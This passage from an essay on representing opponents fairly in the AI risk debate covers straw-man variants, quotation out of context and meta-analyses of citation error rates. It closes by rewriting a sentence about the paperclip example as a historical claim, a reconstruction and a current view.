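- The improvement would make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

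Most items on this list concern whether an argument is worth considering, but the last concerns fairness. For example, the "more charitable interpretation" of Hubinger's 2022 talk would be a harmful iron man if someone used it to accuse Belrose and Pope of misreading Hubinger.

The rule is hard to apply when people disagree about what the speaker meant. Critics sometimes attack a straw man, and then a more sensible reading is the correct one. Before accusing a defender of building an iron man, we need historical evidence that the author meant the weaker version. When Aikin and Casey presented their idea at a conference, the philosopher James Freeman mostly agreed with the thesis but thought "the examples stink," according to their blog post *OSSA Day 3*. One objection to the Cantor example is that the blogger did more to change the subject than to improve what Cantor had said.

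### Exact quotations that mislead

A critic can misrepresent opponents without misquoting them. Aikin and Casey describe the "weak man", in which a critic refutes the weakest of an opponent's real arguments and implies that the rest are no better. In a "hollow man", the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to a vague group, often with the words "some say". Neither is always a fallacy. A teacher may invent a bad argument to show students what is wrong with it, as long as nobody concludes that real opponents are foolish.

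In *Wrenching from Context* (2010), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno analysed quotation out of context in terms of commitments, the claims a speaker has to defend if challenged. On their account, the fallacy consists in unfairly attributing to a speaker a commitment they never took on. Leaving out a qualification is one way to do this, even if every quoted word is accurate.

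Every quotation leaves something out, but an omission is unfair if the missing words would change what the speaker has to defend. By this test, Claude should have kept Yudkowsky's "It could still be Bostrom" in its chronology of the paperclip example, and Belrose and Pope should have mentioned Carlsmith's doubts when they quoted his four steps.

### How often citations go wrong

Nobody has measured how often people misreport each other's views on AI risk, but researchers have checked citations in medical journals since the 1980s. They use "quotation" for any claim that an author supports by citing a source, whether or not it includes the source's exact words. A quotation error means that the source doesn't support the claim, so a misspelled name or wrong page number doesn't count.

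A major error is a claim that the cited source doesn't support at all. One early study found that authors had claimed people with a certain memory disorder keep an intact immediate memory, citing sources that never mentioned the disorder. A minor error doesn't affect the main point, as when an author wrote of 42 patients but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many researchers also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that came from someone else's study.

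*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined the results of 28 such studies. Its update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Quotations with any error | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
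| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Medical authors have not become more careful. The rate fell because Baethge and Jergas changed how they counted. Authors cite each source about 1.56 times on average, but some studies reported only the number of sources. If checkers find 20 errors in an article with 100 sources, the error rate is 20% per source but only

20 / 156 ≈ 13%

per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older 28 studies in the new way, they got 17.0%, almost the same as the new result. They found no improvement over about forty years.

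Even the lower rate adds up quickly. Suppose an author supports an argument with ten citations, and errors are independent. The chance that at least one citation is wrong in some way is

1 − 0.831¹⁰ ≈ 84%,

and the chance of at least one major error is about 57%. The individual studies vary so much that these figures are only a rough guide. Better journals are not much safer, since a journal's standing explains little of the difference in error rates.

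Other fields seem to be no better. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020) reports that one in four of about 250 citations checked in five leading science journals was wrong, misleading or unsupported. The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports a similar figure for historians, whose work is closer to the disputes over AI risk.

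More recently, language models have introduced citations of works that don't exist. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports that an audit of 97.1 million references in medical papers found 4,046 of these, and that the rate has grown more than twelvefold since 2023. That is still only about one reference in 24,000. A reader is far more likely to find a real source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

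Checking citations would catch some errors in the AI risk debate, such as Benthall's statement that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance, but it would help less with disputes about interpretation. Pairs of checkers in the medical studies usually agreed fairly well on what was an error. Their agreement averaged 0.73 in the studies that reported it, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But it was only 0.26 for minor errors in the one study Jergas and Baethge found that scored them separately. Two readers interpreting a parable about a genie would probably agree even less.

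Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read what they cite, to go to the original instead of a review, and to put each reference next to the claim it supports. The study of history journals also recommended giving a page number for every claim. According to the study, editors can't realistically be expected to verify every reference, but a page number makes it easy for a sceptical reader to check one. For a blog post that its author can still edit, the date of the copy cited would similarly help readers check the claim.

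### One sentence rewritten

The sentence "The early authors believed that AI would turn the world into paperclips" is invented, but sentences like it are common. It doesn't name the authors or cite where they wrote this, so it could easily become a hollow man. It also treats an example as a forecast. A writer who wanted to keep it would have to decide which of several claims to make.

As a historical claim, it could become:

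Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003 that he expected hostile AIs to be "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not say how an AI would come to have this goal.

The new version uses "wrote" instead of "believed" because a passing remark may be exaggerated, and it attributes the claim to only one person. Bostrom's conference paper from the same year needs its own sentence because he wrote that a superintelligence *might* do this after a programming mistake.

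As a rational reconstruction, it could become:

> This argument builds on Yudkowsky's 2003 message, but he did not give it there. The first premise comes from the message: a very intelligent machine could want something we find worthless, such as endless paperclips. We have supplied two more premises: nobody knows how to give such a machine the goal its makers choose, and nearly all the goals it might end up with instead would be worthless to us. Together, these premises support the conclusion that a very intelligent machine will probably want something worthless to us.

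The labels are useful even though Yudkowsky later argued for something like both supplied premises. Without the labels, a reader might think he had stated the whole argument in 2003. Truong and colleagues had their language models label unstated premises "implicit", but that word can suggest that the speaker had the premise in mind. "Supplied" makes it clear that the person reconstructing the argument is responsible for the premise.

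As a claim about the author's present view, it could become:

> In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours, no matter how its makers train it.

Even a current view needs a date, because the author may change his mind. This version rightly omits paperclips, since Yudkowsky has complained for years that people take them too literally.

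Different evidence would count against each version. If researchers learned tomorrow how to give an AI any goal they liked, the second premise of the reconstruction would be false and Yudkowsky would have good reason to change his current view, but the sentence about March 2003 would still be true.
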